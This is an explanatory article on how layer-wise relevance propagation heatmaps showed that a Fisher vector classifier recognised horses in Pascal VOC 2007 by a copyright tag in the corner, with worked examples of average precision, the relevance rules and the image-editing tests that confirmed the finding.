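# The copyright tag in Pascal VOC's horse images and how saliency methods exposed it

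## The benchmark, the classifiers and the idea of a saliency map

Pascal VOC 2007 is a public collection of 9,963 photographs that computer vision researchers used for years to compare object-recognition programs. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a line of copyright or source text in a corner or along the bottom, and a leading type of image classifier learned to treat that text ("the tag") as evidence of a horse. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) reported the fault in *Analyzing Classifiers* after tracing the classifier's scores back to pixels. On horses, the classifier had scored within about one point of a deep neural network that relied on the animal itself, so its benchmark results had not revealed the fault.

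### Pascal VOC 2007

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a score for each kind of object it covers. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers using photographs with known labels. Researchers then measure its performance on a test set, which contains photographs not used in training. Laboratories can compare their results only if they use the same photographs and the same scoring. The Pascal Visual Object Classes (VOC) challenge, a yearly competition from 2005 to 2012, supplied both. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, by its organisers Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes it as the accepted benchmark for object detection.

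For the 2007 edition, the organisers took photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr and labelled 20 classes: people, six kinds of animal, seven kinds of vehicle and six household objects. One photograph can carry several labels, since a picture of a rider contains both a person and a horse. Annotators also drew a bounding box, an upright rectangle, around each of the 24,640 objects. The two main tasks were classification, which means deciding whether an image contains at least one horse, for example, and detection, which means finding where the horses are. The copyright tag concerns classification, but researchers later used the boxes to measure how much of a classifier's evidence lay outside the object.

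The organisers divided the collection into 5,011 images for training and validation and 4,952 for testing. Horses appear in 287 of the training and validation images and 274 of the test images, so a fifth of the horse pictures is roughly 110 photographs. The classes have nearly the same distribution in both halves, according to *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007). This is good practice for a fair test, but it also means that an oddity of the collection is likely to appear in both halves, so a classifier can learn it in training and benefit from it in the test.

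### Average precision

About 5.5% of the test images contain a horse, so a program that always answered "no horse" would be right on more than 94% of them. Everingham and colleagues rejected plain accuracy for this reason. For each class, entrants instead submitted a confidence for every image, and the organisers scored the resulting ranking by its average precision (AP).

Suppose a classifier ranks six test images, three of which contain a horse, as follows. Precision at a given rank is the share of images at or above that rank that contain a horse. Recall is the share of all horse images that are at or above that rank.

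| Rank | Confidence | Horse? | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.81 | no | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0.77 | yes | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 |
| 5 | 0.32 | no | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/3 |
| 6 | 0.10 | no | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/3 |

The simplest form of AP averages the precision at the ranks where a horse turns up: (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.75) / 3, or 0.81. The 2007 competition used an eleven-point version. It takes the recall levels 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, finds for each level the best precision that the ranking achieves at that recall or any higher one, and averages the eleven values:

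$$AP = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{r \in \{0,\,0.1,\,\ldots,\,1\}} \max_{\tilde r \ge r} p(\tilde r)$$

Here $p(\tilde r)$ is the precision measured at recall $\tilde r$. In the example, the best precision is 1.00 for the four levels from 0 to 0.3 and 0.75, reached at rank 4, for the seven levels from 0.4 to 1. The result is (4 × 1.00 + 7 × 0.75) / 11 = 0.84, or 84%. Taking the maximum smooths out small dips in the curve, so the 0.67 at rank 3 does not affect the result.

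AP depends only on the order of the images, so it would be the same whether the image at rank 3 was placed there because of a horse's head or a line of text in the corner. But AP is lower for a classifier that finds only one easy subset of a class, which limits the score that the tag alone could have produced. Suppose a program detected only the tag and ordered all the other images at random. If the tag were on a fifth of the horse images in the test set and on no other images, precision would be perfect at recall 0, 0.1 and 0.2 and would then fall towards chance, for an AP of about 0.3. The classifier that Bach and colleagues examined reached 0.80 on horses, so it must have used other evidence as well.

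### The two classifiers

The Fisher vector classifier is a design that predates the dominance of deep learning. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) give its settings in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The program scales a photograph to at most 480 pixels a side, converts it to grey and covers it with a dense grid of small patches. For each patch it computes a local descriptor, a list of numbers that summarises the edges and texture there. A statistical model of the descriptors from the whole training set provides a vocabulary of 256 typical patterns. The program records how the photograph's patches deviate, on average, from each pattern, and this record is the Fisher vector. It makes one vector for the whole image, one for each of three strips and one for each quarter, then joins the eight into a list of roughly 330,000 numbers. For each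 class, a linear model multiplies every number by a learned weight and adds up the products. Because each region has its own weights, a pattern that keeps appearing at the bottom left can count heavily there and hardly at all elsewhere. Lapuschkin and colleagues think this partly explains why the classifier relied so heavily on background.

The deep network is a convolutional neural network, a stack of layers that each apply small learned filters to the output of the layer below. Early layers tend to respond to edges and corners, later ones to parts of objects. Bach and colleagues started from a published network already trained to sort ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, into 1,000 categories. They gave it 20 outputs for the Pascal classes and trained it further on Pascal photographs. The network received each photograph as ten square crops: the four corners, the centre and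 the mirror image of each. ImageNet's categories include "zebra" and "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse, so the network had filters suited to horse-like animals before training on Pascal.

Averaged over the 20 classes, the deep network had an AP of 72.12, against 59.99 for the Fisher vector classifier. The gap was about 24 points on sheep but only about 1 point on horses, where the deep network scored 81.60 and the Fisher vector classifier 80.45.

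The two classifiers are hard to compare cleanly because the Fisher vector classifier learned from the 2007 training photographs, while the deep network's Pascal training used those of the 2012 edition. *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, a retrospective by Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, explains that the organisers released an entirely new set of images each year up to 2008 and added to the 2008 set after that. The 2012 photographs should therefore include none from the 2007 edition. If the deep network ignored the tag, possible reasons include its depth, its initial training on ImageNet and the different Pascal photographs it learned from.

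### What an attribution method measures

A classifier gives each photograph one number per class. An attribution method takes the classifier, a photograph and one of these numbers, and returns a score for every pixel. Colouring the pixels by score produces a heatmap. Researchers also call these methods and heatmaps saliency methods and saliency maps, but they sometimes reserve those terms for methods that use gradients, which measure something different from the others.

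Gradient saliency uses the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel to measure which pixels would change the score most if altered slightly. Relevance measures how much each pixel contributed to the score the classifier actually gave. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the method used in the Pascal VOC case, computes relevance by passing the score backwards through the classifier and dividing it up at each step, so that in its pure form the pixel scores add up to the output. Relevance can also be negative. For a photograph of sheep, Bach and colleagues found that the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap showed positive relevance for the grass and negative relevance for a human face.

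Gradient saliency and relevance can rank the same features differently. For example, a toy classifier might compute its horse score as three times the amount of mane-like texture in an image plus one times the amount of corner lettering. A photograph with no mane-like texture and five units of lettering would then score 5. Gradient saliency ranks the mane first, with 3 against 1, because adding a little mane would raise the score fastest. Relevance assigns all 5 points to the lettering and none to the mane, so it explains why this photograph got a high score, while the gradient highlights a feature the photograph doesn't contain.

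Lapuschkin and colleagues saw something similar in a neural network that played the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Gradient maps peaked near the ball rather than on it, at the places where the ball's presence would have changed the network's predictions most. They also did not highlight the tunnels that the network had learned to dig through the wall, whereas LRP marked both the ball and the tunnels. This group has an interest in LRP, having developed much of it, and one arcade game is a narrow basis for ranking methods. But the distinction between relevance and sensitivity does not depend on that experiment. Samek and Müller (2019), in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also distinguish heatmaps of the most relevant pixels from heatmaps of the most sensitive parts of an input.

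To find out how the score changes without the lettering, a researcher has to remove the lettering, run the classifier again and compare the two scores. Neither kind of heatmap records this change. The intervention test therefore gives separate evidence, which matters most for complicated classifiers, where different attribution methods can divide the same score in different ways.

### Artifacts, shortcuts and Clever Hans

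The tag is an artifact, a feature of a dataset that comes from how people gathered the data rather than from the thing to be recognised. In Pascal VOC 2007 it appears distinctively on horse pictures, so it has a spurious correlation with the label "horse", a link that holds in the dataset but need not hold elsewhere. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link and scores well on the benchmark.

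A classifier can learn a shortcut even when the dataset contains no artifact. The same Fisher vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water beneath them, and boats are usually on water. But when Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it on an image of a shipwreck on dry land, it labelled the wreck an aeroplane. The copyright tag is a starker case because copyright text has nothing to do with horses outside the collection.

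Researchers use the name of a real horse, Clever Hans, for right answers reached through an unintended cue. Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, and appeared to do arithmetic, read German and tell the time, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In September 1904 a commission that included a circus manager found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under varied conditions. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) reports that 90 to 100% of the answers were right when the questioner knew the solution, and at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans answered correctly in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He was responding to small movements that questioners made without knowing it. They leaned forward slightly after posing the problem, which started the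 tapping, and jerked their heads up a little when the count was right, which stopped it.

Testing Hans on more sums would not have revealed that he relied on a cue, because he answered correctly as long as the cue was there. Pfungst made progress by removing one source of information at a time, which amounts to an intervention test.

The Pascal VOC case took much longer to come to light. The organisers downloaded the photographs in January 2007 and dated their development kit 7 June 2007. Bach and colleagues released their preprint on 1 December 2015, and the conference version followed in 2016. Lapuschkin and colleagues, largely the same team, made the case famous with a 2019 paper in *Nature Communications*. They write that the artifact went undetected for "almost a decade", while Samek and Müller write only of "many years". The preprint came eight and a half years after the development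 kit, so "almost a decade" is a rounded figure.

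## How relevance propagation traces a Fisher vector score back to pixels

To explain a Fisher vector score, LRP has to go back through every calculation that produced it. Bach and colleagues used a standard classifier design, built with a public toolkit from Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues (2011), who compared several classifiers of this family in *The devil is in the details*. Chatfield, Lempitsky and colleagues reported a mean AP of 61.69 over the 20 Pascal classes, close to the 59.99 that Bach and colleagues obtained.

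### From photograph to score

The program converts the photograph to grey and computes scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) descriptors on a dense grid. Each descriptor divides a square patch into 16 cells and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each cell, giving 128 numbers per patch. The cells are 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels wide, so the patches are roughly 16 to 40 pixels wide and the program can pick up the same pattern at four sizes.

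Published accounts differ on the spacing of the grid. Lapuschkin and colleagues give 4, 6, 8 and 10 pixels for the four patch sizes. *Approximate Fisher Kernels of non-iid Image Models for Image Categorization* (2015), which follows the toolkit paper's set-up, gives 3 pixels throughout and about 60,000 patches per image. Bach and colleagues counted 69,000 descriptors per image on average, which fits the 3-pixel grid. On a photograph of 480 by 360 pixels, that grid has 19,200 points and would produce about 77,000 descriptors at four sizes, before subtracting patches lost at the borders and the low-contrast patches that the toolkit discards. The wider spacings would produce only about 20,000.

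Principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which the descriptors vary most, then shortens each descriptor from 128 numbers to 80. Chatfield and colleagues found that this improved accuracy and saved memory.

The vocabulary of 256 typical patterns is a Gaussian mixture model. Each component is a bell-shaped cloud in the 80-dimensional space of descriptors, with a centre $\mu_k$, a spread $\sigma_k$ in each direction and a weight $\pi_k$, the share of descriptors it accounts for. The program fits these clouds to descriptors from the training photographs without using the labels. For any descriptor $l$, the model gives the probability $\gamma_k(l)$ that the descriptor belongs to component $k$. A descriptor between two clouds might have a probability of 0.7 for one and 0.3 for the other.

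The Fisher vector records how the descriptors deviate from the clouds. For component $k$, each descriptor contributes

$$\Psi_{\mu_k}(l) = \frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{\pi_k}}\,\frac{l-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \Psi_{\sigma_k}(l) = \frac{\gamma_k(l)}{\sqrt{2\pi_k}}\left(\frac{(l-\mu_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}-1\right)$$

The left-hand formula measures which side of the centre the descriptor lies on and how far away it is. The right-hand formula is positive if the descriptor lies further from the centre than usual and negative if it lies closer. Each formula yields 80 numbers per component, so 256 components yield 2 × 80 × 256 = 40,960 numbers. Bach and colleagues' version has one extra number per component, for how often the component occurs, which adds less than 1%. The program averages the contributions of all descriptors, and an image with a typical mix of patches would have averages near zero.

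The classifier uses a separate Fisher vector for each of eight regions, which come from grids of 1×1, 3×1 and 2×2. In the whole-image vector, lettering in the bottom-left corner changes the same numbers as lettering on a bus or a shop front. But it also affects the vectors for the bottom strip and the bottom-left quarter, which have their own weights. These effects add up, so a pattern can count most where the strip and the quarter overlap, which is one sixth of the picture. Small regions also dilute a small mark less, since a line of text makes up about four times as large a share of the descriptors in its quarter as in the whole image.

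Two normalisation steps follow. Power normalisation replaces each number with the square root of its absolute value and keeps the sign, so 0.09 becomes 0.3 and 0.0001 becomes 0.01. This reduces the ratio between them from 900 to 30. Length normalisation then divides the vector by its length, which puts all photographs on the same scale.

Finally, a linear support vector machine computes the score. There is one per class, and training looks for weights that separate photographs with horses from all the others by as wide a margin as possible. If $\Phi(x)_d$ is the normalised number in dimension $d$ of the vector, $w_d$ its weight and $b$ a constant, the horse score is

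$$f(x) = b + \sum_d w_d\,\Phi(x)_d$$

### Dividing the score

LRP comes from Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), who introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. They define it by constraints, of which the main one is conservation: the relevance at every stage must add up to the score. For the Fisher vector classifier, with relevance $R_d$ for dimensions, $R_l$ for descriptors and $R_p$ for pixels, this means

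$$\sum_p R_p = \sum_l R_l = \sum_d R_d = f(x)$$

Many divisions satisfy this equation, including bad ones. The same paper gives the example of dividing a positive score in proportion to the absolute size of each input's contribution. The total is correct, but every input appears to support the class, even those that lowered the score. LRP therefore adds the principle that each input should receive relevance in proportion to what it contributed when the classifier computed the score.

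For the dimensions of the vector this is easy, because the support vector machine only adds up products. Each dimension receives its own product and an equal part of the constant, where $D$ is the number of dimensions:

$$R_d = w_d\,\Phi(x)_d + \frac{b}{D}$$

The relevance of each dimension then passes to the descriptors. If $m_d(l)$ is what descriptor $l$ contributed to dimension $d$ under the Fisher vector formulas, its relevance is

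$$R_l = \sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l')}$$

Each descriptor receives a fraction of a dimension's relevance equal to its share of that dimension. A descriptor outside a region contributes nothing to that region's dimensions, so it receives none of their relevance. If no descriptor contributed to a dimension, all descriptors receive equal parts of its relevance.

Suppose a photograph has three descriptors: A on a line of text, B on a horse's back and C on grass. Its Fisher vector has two dimensions, with relevance 0.50 and 0.30, which add up to the score of 0.80.

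| Descriptor | Contribution to dimension 1 | Share of 0.50 | Contribution to dimension 2 | Share of 0.30 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (text) | 6 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| B (horse) | 3 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| C (grass) | 1 | 0.05 | −2 | −0.20 | −0.15 |
| Sum | 10 | 0.50 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

C has negative relevance because it lowered dimension 2, which supported the class. The three values still add up to 0.80.

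In the last step, each descriptor spreads its relevance evenly over the pixels of its patch, and each pixel adds up what it receives from all the patches that cover it:

$$R_p = \sum_{l\,:\,p\,\in\,\mathrm{area}(l)} \frac{R_l}{|\mathrm{area}(l)|}$$

If A's patch is 16 pixels wide, it has 256 pixels and each receives about 0.0016. If B's patch is 40 pixels wide, it has 1,600 pixels and each receives about 0.0003. The text would look brighter on the heatmap even though the horse contributed more to the score. Comparing two parts of a picture therefore requires adding up the relevance over each area instead of judging by the brightest spot. The original LRP paper also divides all values by the largest one in the image before colouring them, so equally bright spots in two heatmaps can represent very different amounts of relevance.

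### The stabiliser

A descriptor's contribution to a dimension can be positive or negative, so large contributions can almost cancel out. The denominator of the fraction is then close to zero, and the shares become very large.

Suppose another dimension has the same weight as dimension 1 above, but A contributes 10 to it and B contributes −9.9. The sum is 0.1, a hundredth of dimension 1's. Because power normalisation takes a square root, this dimension's relevance is a tenth of dimension 1's, 0.05 instead of 0.50. A receives 0.05 × 10 / 0.1 = 5 and B receives 0.05 × (−9.9) / 0.1 = −4.95. These add up to 0.05, as conservation requires, but a dimension that hardly affected the score would dominate the heatmap.

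The remedy is to add a constant $\varepsilon$, the stabiliser, to the denominator, with the sign of the sum so that it always moves the denominator away from zero:

$$R_l = \sum_d R_d\,\frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l') + \varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\sum_{l'} m_d(l')\right)}$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, A receives 0.05 × 10 / 1.1 = 0.45 and B receives −0.45. The two shares now add up to about 0.005, so roughly 91% of this dimension's relevance is lost. Dimension 1, whose contributions add up to 10, loses only 9%. The stabiliser thus mostly suppresses dimensions in which contributions cancel, but relevance is no longer exactly conserved.

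Bach and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 100$ for their Fisher vector heatmaps. That value would remove almost all the relevance in the toy example, but a real photograph has tens of thousands of descriptors. If 69,000 descriptors were independent draws from the mixture model, their contributions to a whole-image dimension would typically sum to about 260 in magnitude (the square root of 69,000), and about 72% of the relevance would survive. Real photographs repeat the same textures, which should make many sums larger. This rough estimate suggests that the loss is still substantial. The heatmaps therefore show which areas contributed more than others, but they don't show exactly where each point of the score came from.

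The team also tried distributing relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. This conserves the total and divides by a number near zero only when all contributions are tiny, but it ignores whether a descriptor raised or lowered a dimension. The stabilised rule did better in their perturbation check.

### The deep network's rule and the coarser heatmaps

For the deep network, the researchers used the alpha-beta rule, which divides relevance separately among the inputs that excite a neuron and those that inhibit it. The input that one neuron sends to another is its activation times the weight of the connection. Let $p_{ij}$ be neuron $i$'s share of all the positive input that neuron $j$ receives, and $n_{ij}$ its share of all the negative input. Then

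$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\,(\alpha\,p_{ij} - \beta\,n_{ij}), \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1$$

Bach and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. (Lapuschkin and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and $\beta = -1$.) Inputs of 10 and −9.9 to a neuron with relevance 0.05 now receive 0.10 and −0.05. Positive and negative inputs never cancel in a denominator, so the shares stay moderate and, ignoring the neurons' constant terms, still add up to 0.05.

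The rule suits this network because its hidden neurons never have negative outputs, so whether one neuron excites or inhibits the next depends only on the sign of the connecting weight. But in a Fisher vector, a negative contribution may mean only that a descriptor lies on one side of a cloud's centre.

Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), a group that includes several of LRP's developers, later reported in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* that using the alpha-beta rule throughout a network gives clear-looking heatmaps that barely differ between classes. For a photograph with a cat and a dog, the heatmaps for the two classes highlighted much the same areas. A heatmap centred on a horse is therefore weaker evidence about the deep network than it seems, since the rule might highlight the animal whichever class the researcher asked about. The group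 recommends different rules for different layers. However, it also tested the same Pascal network without relying on LRP, by covering either the labelled objects or the background with average colours. Covering the objects lowered the scores more, especially for small objects, which supports the view that the network relies mainly on objects, at least on average over the classes.

The Fisher vector heatmaps look blurrier than the deep network's, even though the Fisher vector classifier works on larger images (up to 480 pixels a side, compared with the network's 227-by-227 crops). In the network, a separate weight connects each pixel to the neurons above it, so LRP can give neighbouring pixels different shares of relevance. A SIFT descriptor pools the pixels of each cell into a histogram, so LRP spreads the descriptor's relevance evenly over the patch. With a 3-pixel grid and four patch sizes,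 nearly 400 patches cover a typical pixel. A thin line of text therefore appears as a blob that extends well beyond the letters. The horse heatmaps can still locate the evidence in a corner, but someone has to look at the photograph to identify it.

### The perturbation check

A heatmap can look plausible without reflecting what the classifier uses. The original LRP paper tested its heatmaps by "pixel flipping" on handwritten digits, turning black pixels white and white pixels black. The score for the correct digit fell sharply when the researchers flipped the most relevant pixels first, and very slowly when they started with pixels whose relevance was near zero.

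Photographs are harder to alter in a neutral way. Blurring a patch can make it look like sky or water, which might raise the score for aeroplanes or boats, and random colours create sharp edges that other classes respond to. Changing a single pixel also means recomputing every descriptor that covers it. For the Fisher vector classifier, Bach and colleagues therefore left the pixels alone and replaced descriptors with random draws from the mixture model. They started with the most relevant descriptor and replaced 10,000 per image, about 14% of the average total, measuring the score after every 100. If $f(x^{(i)})$ is the score at measurement $i$ of $I$, the quality of an ordering is its average fall in score:

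$$A = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\left(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\right)$$

A better ordering has a higher $A$ because the score falls sooner. The researchers ran the procedure five times on each of 5,774 correct detections across the 20 classes. Replacing descriptors in order of relevance lowered the scores faster than in random order, and the rule with $\varepsilon = 100$ performed best of those they tried.

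This result is good evidence that the relevance values identify descriptors on which the score depends, though much of it follows from the arithmetic of this classifier. A random draw from the mixture model contributes nothing to the Fisher vector on average, so replacing a descriptor with one effectively deletes its contribution. Apart from the normalisation steps, the score is a weighted sum of these contributions, so deleting those that raised it most should lower it. This simple structure is also a reason to trust LRP more on a Fisher vector classifier than on a deep network, where many nonlinear layers separate the pixels from the score.

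The check uses only the order of the relevance values, so it does not show that the amounts are right. It also tests only the relevance of descriptors, not the even spreading over pixels that produces the visible heatmap. Because it averages over all 20 classes, it cannot confirm that a particular horse photograph gets its score from the tag. That requires an intervention test on the photograph. An ordering by visual contrast alone might also beat random order, so beating it does not refute the later criticism that some heatmaps just follow whatever stands out in a picture.

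## What the heatmaps showed on horse images and what editing the images confirmed

Bach and colleagues found the tag while studying how much image classifiers rely on context, meaning everything in a photograph apart from the object. People had speculated about this since the Pascal VOC challenge. The dataset's bounding boxes offered a rough way to check, because relevance well outside a horse's box has to come from something other than the horse.

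Bach and colleagues expected the Fisher vector classifier to use context, since it summarises the whole photograph. They were less sure about deep networks, because some successful systems of the time cut each test photograph into many crops (144 in one ImageNet winner, 500 in one system for Pascal VOC), and a tight crop contains little context. The researchers therefore gave their network only a few large crops and did not use the bounding boxes to cut out objects, so that both classifiers could learn from the surroundings.

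The first Fisher vector heatmaps looked sensible. They highlighted the wheels of bicycles, the rails under trains and the tableware on dining tables. Rails are not part of a train, but a person might also use them to recognize one.

### Two nearly equal scores

The researchers then asked whether a high score means a classifier has learned good features. They chose boats and horses, two classes on which the Fisher vector classifier came close to the deep network. The table shows AP in percent for these classes and the other animals.

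| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.2 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.3 |
| Cow | 47.60 | 61.10 | 13.5 |
| Cat | 59.92 | 81.10 | 21.2 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.5 |
| Dog | 42.28 | 76.17 | 33.9 |
| Bird | 45.90 | 80.77 | 34.9 |

The horse scores look odd in hindsight, because the Fisher vector classifier trailed by only about one point on horses but by 13 to 35 points on the other five animals. Nobody could have worked out why from the table alone. Many of the horse photographs come from riding competitions, so a classifier that does well on people (85.10) and poorly on cats might benefit from riders and fences without using the tag.

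Two of the published mean APs don't match the class scores they summarize. In the conference version, Bach and colleagues give the Fisher vector classifier's mean AP as 55.99, but the 20 class scores in the same table average 59.99. The preprint and the 2019 paper also have 59.99, so 55.99 is a misprint. The deep network's class scores average 71.76, slightly below the 72.12 printed in all three versions. Neither discrepancy affects the comparison on horses.

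### The bottom-left corner

For one photograph of a horse, the deep network's heatmap showed relevance on the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's showed it almost entirely in the bottom-left corner, which contained no part of the horse. When the researchers looked closely at that corner, they found a line of copyright text.

Samek and Müller, who both worked on the study, later wrote that in extreme cases an explanation can expose a fault from a single test image, and they gave the tag as their example. One heatmap was enough to raise the suspicion that the classifier was using the tag, but it could not show whether the classifier relied on such text in general or whether that image was an exception.

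Bach and colleagues therefore averaged the heatmaps of a random sample of 47 to 177 photographs for each class. The Fisher vector model's average heatmap for horses had much of its relevance in the bottom-left corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues, who brought the heatmaps to a common shape before averaging them, describe the relevance as also covering the bottom edge. The deep network's average relevance lay around the centre of the picture, where the horses usually are.

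Averaging the heatmaps worked well here because the tag appears in one part of the picture. Horses appear in different places and poses, so their relevance spreads out in the average, while the tag's relevance accumulates in one place. A misleading object that changed position between photographs would have looked faint and spread out, and might have escaped notice. An average also cannot distinguish strong relevance in a few photographs from weak relevance in all of them.

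After looking at the photographs themselves, Lapuschkin and colleagues report similar text at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse images, in both the training and test halves. They trace the tagged photographs to a single horse-themed online image repository. Samek and Müller write instead that the organisers collected the photographs automatically from Flickr, and that horse pictures in particular "were very often copyrighted with a watermark". The accounts could both be true if the repository, or a photographer who supplied it, also posted pictures on Flickr, but neither paper states this.

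A common origin would explain why the text is so useful to a classifier. Tags from one source are likely to have the same wording, typeface and position, so the Fisher vector classifier needs to learn only one local pattern to recognise them in the test half, where photographs from that source appear at about the same rate.

Many of the other horse photographs show horses jumping hurdles in competitions, and the Fisher vector classifier also treated the hurdles as evidence. Lapuschkin and colleagues think these simple, repetitive features explain why so little relevance fell on the horses. A horse's outline changes with pose and camera angle, while a striped pole or a line of print looks much the same each time. When the team later clustered the heatmaps, relying on tags and relying on hurdles emerged as distinct strategies.

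### Boats and water

In the boat photographs, most of the Fisher vector relevance fell on the water below the boat, and the average heatmap for landscape-format photographs was brightest along the bottom. The deep network's relevance fell on the boats.

Individual heatmaps suggest that the Fisher vector classifier had learned something close to "open water with a clear horizon". Boats wholly below the horizon received negative relevance because they hid part of the water. A person standing in front of the water also received negative relevance, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs. Masts that crossed the horizon received positive relevance. In the deep network's heatmaps, people sitting or working on a boat often received positive relevance, and boats below the horizon did not receive negative relevance.

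For aeroplanes, the Fisher vector classifier similarly responded to both the aircraft and clear sky in the upper corners of the image. Trees or parts of the plane that interrupted the sky received negative relevance.

Bach and colleagues predicted that the Fisher vector classifier would do much worse on boats out of the water, and its failure on the shipwreck on dry land fits that prediction. The classifier's reliance on water would have been much easier to guess than its reliance on the copyright tag. People might think of water as a clue for recognising boats and check by collecting pictures of boats in dry dock, but they would be unlikely to think of collecting horse pictures without a particular copyright line.

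### A measure of context

To compare classes, the researchers reduced each heatmap to a single number, the outside-inside relevance ratio:

$$\mu = \frac{\bar R_{\text{outside}}}{\bar R_{\text{inside}}}$$

Here $\bar R_{\text{outside}}$ is the average relevance of pixels outside the boxes for the class, and $\bar R_{\text{inside}}$ is the average for pixels inside them. In the 2019 paper, both averages include only pixels with positive relevance. A ratio of 1 means that a background pixel carried, on average, as much evidence as an object pixel, and a ratio near 0 means that nearly all the evidence lay on the object. The researchers averaged the ratio over the photographs of each class.

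Bounding boxes show only roughly where an object is. Bach and colleagues point out that the box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle also contains a lot of sky, which the ratio counts as part of the aeroplane.

The table gives the ratios for some of the 20 classes.

| Class | Fisher vector classifier | Deep network |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Bird | 0.61 | 0.17 |
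| Sofa | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Chair | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Horse | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Train | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Motorbike | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Car | 0.17 | 0.21 |

The measure clearly picked out boats and aeroplanes, but not horses. At 0.40, horses ranked eighth of the 20 classes, just below the Fisher vector average of 0.43. Comparing the two classifiers would not have made horses stand out much either. The Fisher vector ratio was nearly four times the deep network's for boats but only 1.4 times for horses, a smaller difference than for cows, cats, dogs or sheep.

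One reason is that the class figure averages over all the horse photographs, and only about a fifth of them have the tag. If those had a ratio of 1.0 and the rest had 0.25, the same as motorbikes, the average would be 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40. These ratios are invented, but they show that a class can have an ordinary average even if the classifier depends heavily on background in some of its pictures.

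The ratio also hides small features within a single photograph. Suppose a horse's box covers a third of the picture, a line of text outside the box receives as much relevance in total as everything inside it, and all the other pixels receive tiny positive amounts. The area outside the box is twice the area inside, so the ratio is about 0.5. That would suggest a classifier that concentrates on the object, even though half of the evidence comes from the text. If a horse reaches the bottom edge of the frame, its box may include the text, which then counts as part of the horse.

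Lapuschkin and colleagues plotted the ratio against AP and suggested that a classifier may score better on classes where it concentrates on the object. Leaving aside boats and aeroplanes, horses had the highest ratio of the seven classes with a Fisher vector AP above 60. That was a faint hint of a problem, but trains were almost level at 0.38, and the rails beneath them are an innocent explanation for their ratio. The average heatmap revealed far more because it showed where the evidence was.

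Across all 20 classes, the ratios are also weaker evidence than one might expect that the Fisher vector classifier generally uses more context than the deep network. It had the higher ratio in 12 classes, and the deep network had the higher ratio in the other eight, including chairs, sofas and people. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the deep network's high ratios for furniture to cluttered living rooms, where sofas, chairs and tables appear together so often that they are hard to learn separately.

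### Removing the tag and pasting it elsewhere

To find out how the classifiers would score the pictures without the tag, the researchers edited the photographs and ran both classifiers again.

Removing the tag from a horse photograph lowered the Fisher vector classifier's score from above the threshold to below it, so the classifier no longer recognised a horse. The deep network's score hardly changed. The edit left the animal itself intact, so it should have little effect on a classifier that recognises horses by their appearance.

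Lapuschkin and colleagues also tried the reverse. They placed a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse. When they added the tag to the same picture, it reported one. In the main text of the published version, they describe this as a change from "car" to "horse", although the classifier consists of 20 separate yes-or-no detectors, one per class. The tag could therefore make the horse detector respond without stopping the car detector from responding. Their more detailed account in the supplement covers only the horse result.

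Without the tag, the horse and its surroundings in this photograph were not enough to reach the classifier's threshold. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a car showed that it can push an image over the threshold even when there is no horse. A sceptic could argue that removing the tag left an unnatural patch that confused the classifier, but it is hard to see how that could explain why adding the tag to a car made the classifier detect a horse. The deep network's steady response also suggests that the editing did not damage the picture in general.

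A car on a city street would have been a stricter test, because grass is a common background for horses and the meadow may have brought the car picture close to the threshold before the researchers added the text. Pasting different text in the same corner would have shown whether the classifier needed this particular tag or would respond to any small print. The papers show only a few edited pictures and don't include a count of how many the researchers tried. The edits establish that the tag caused the classifier's decision in those pictures, but not how often this happened across the dataset.

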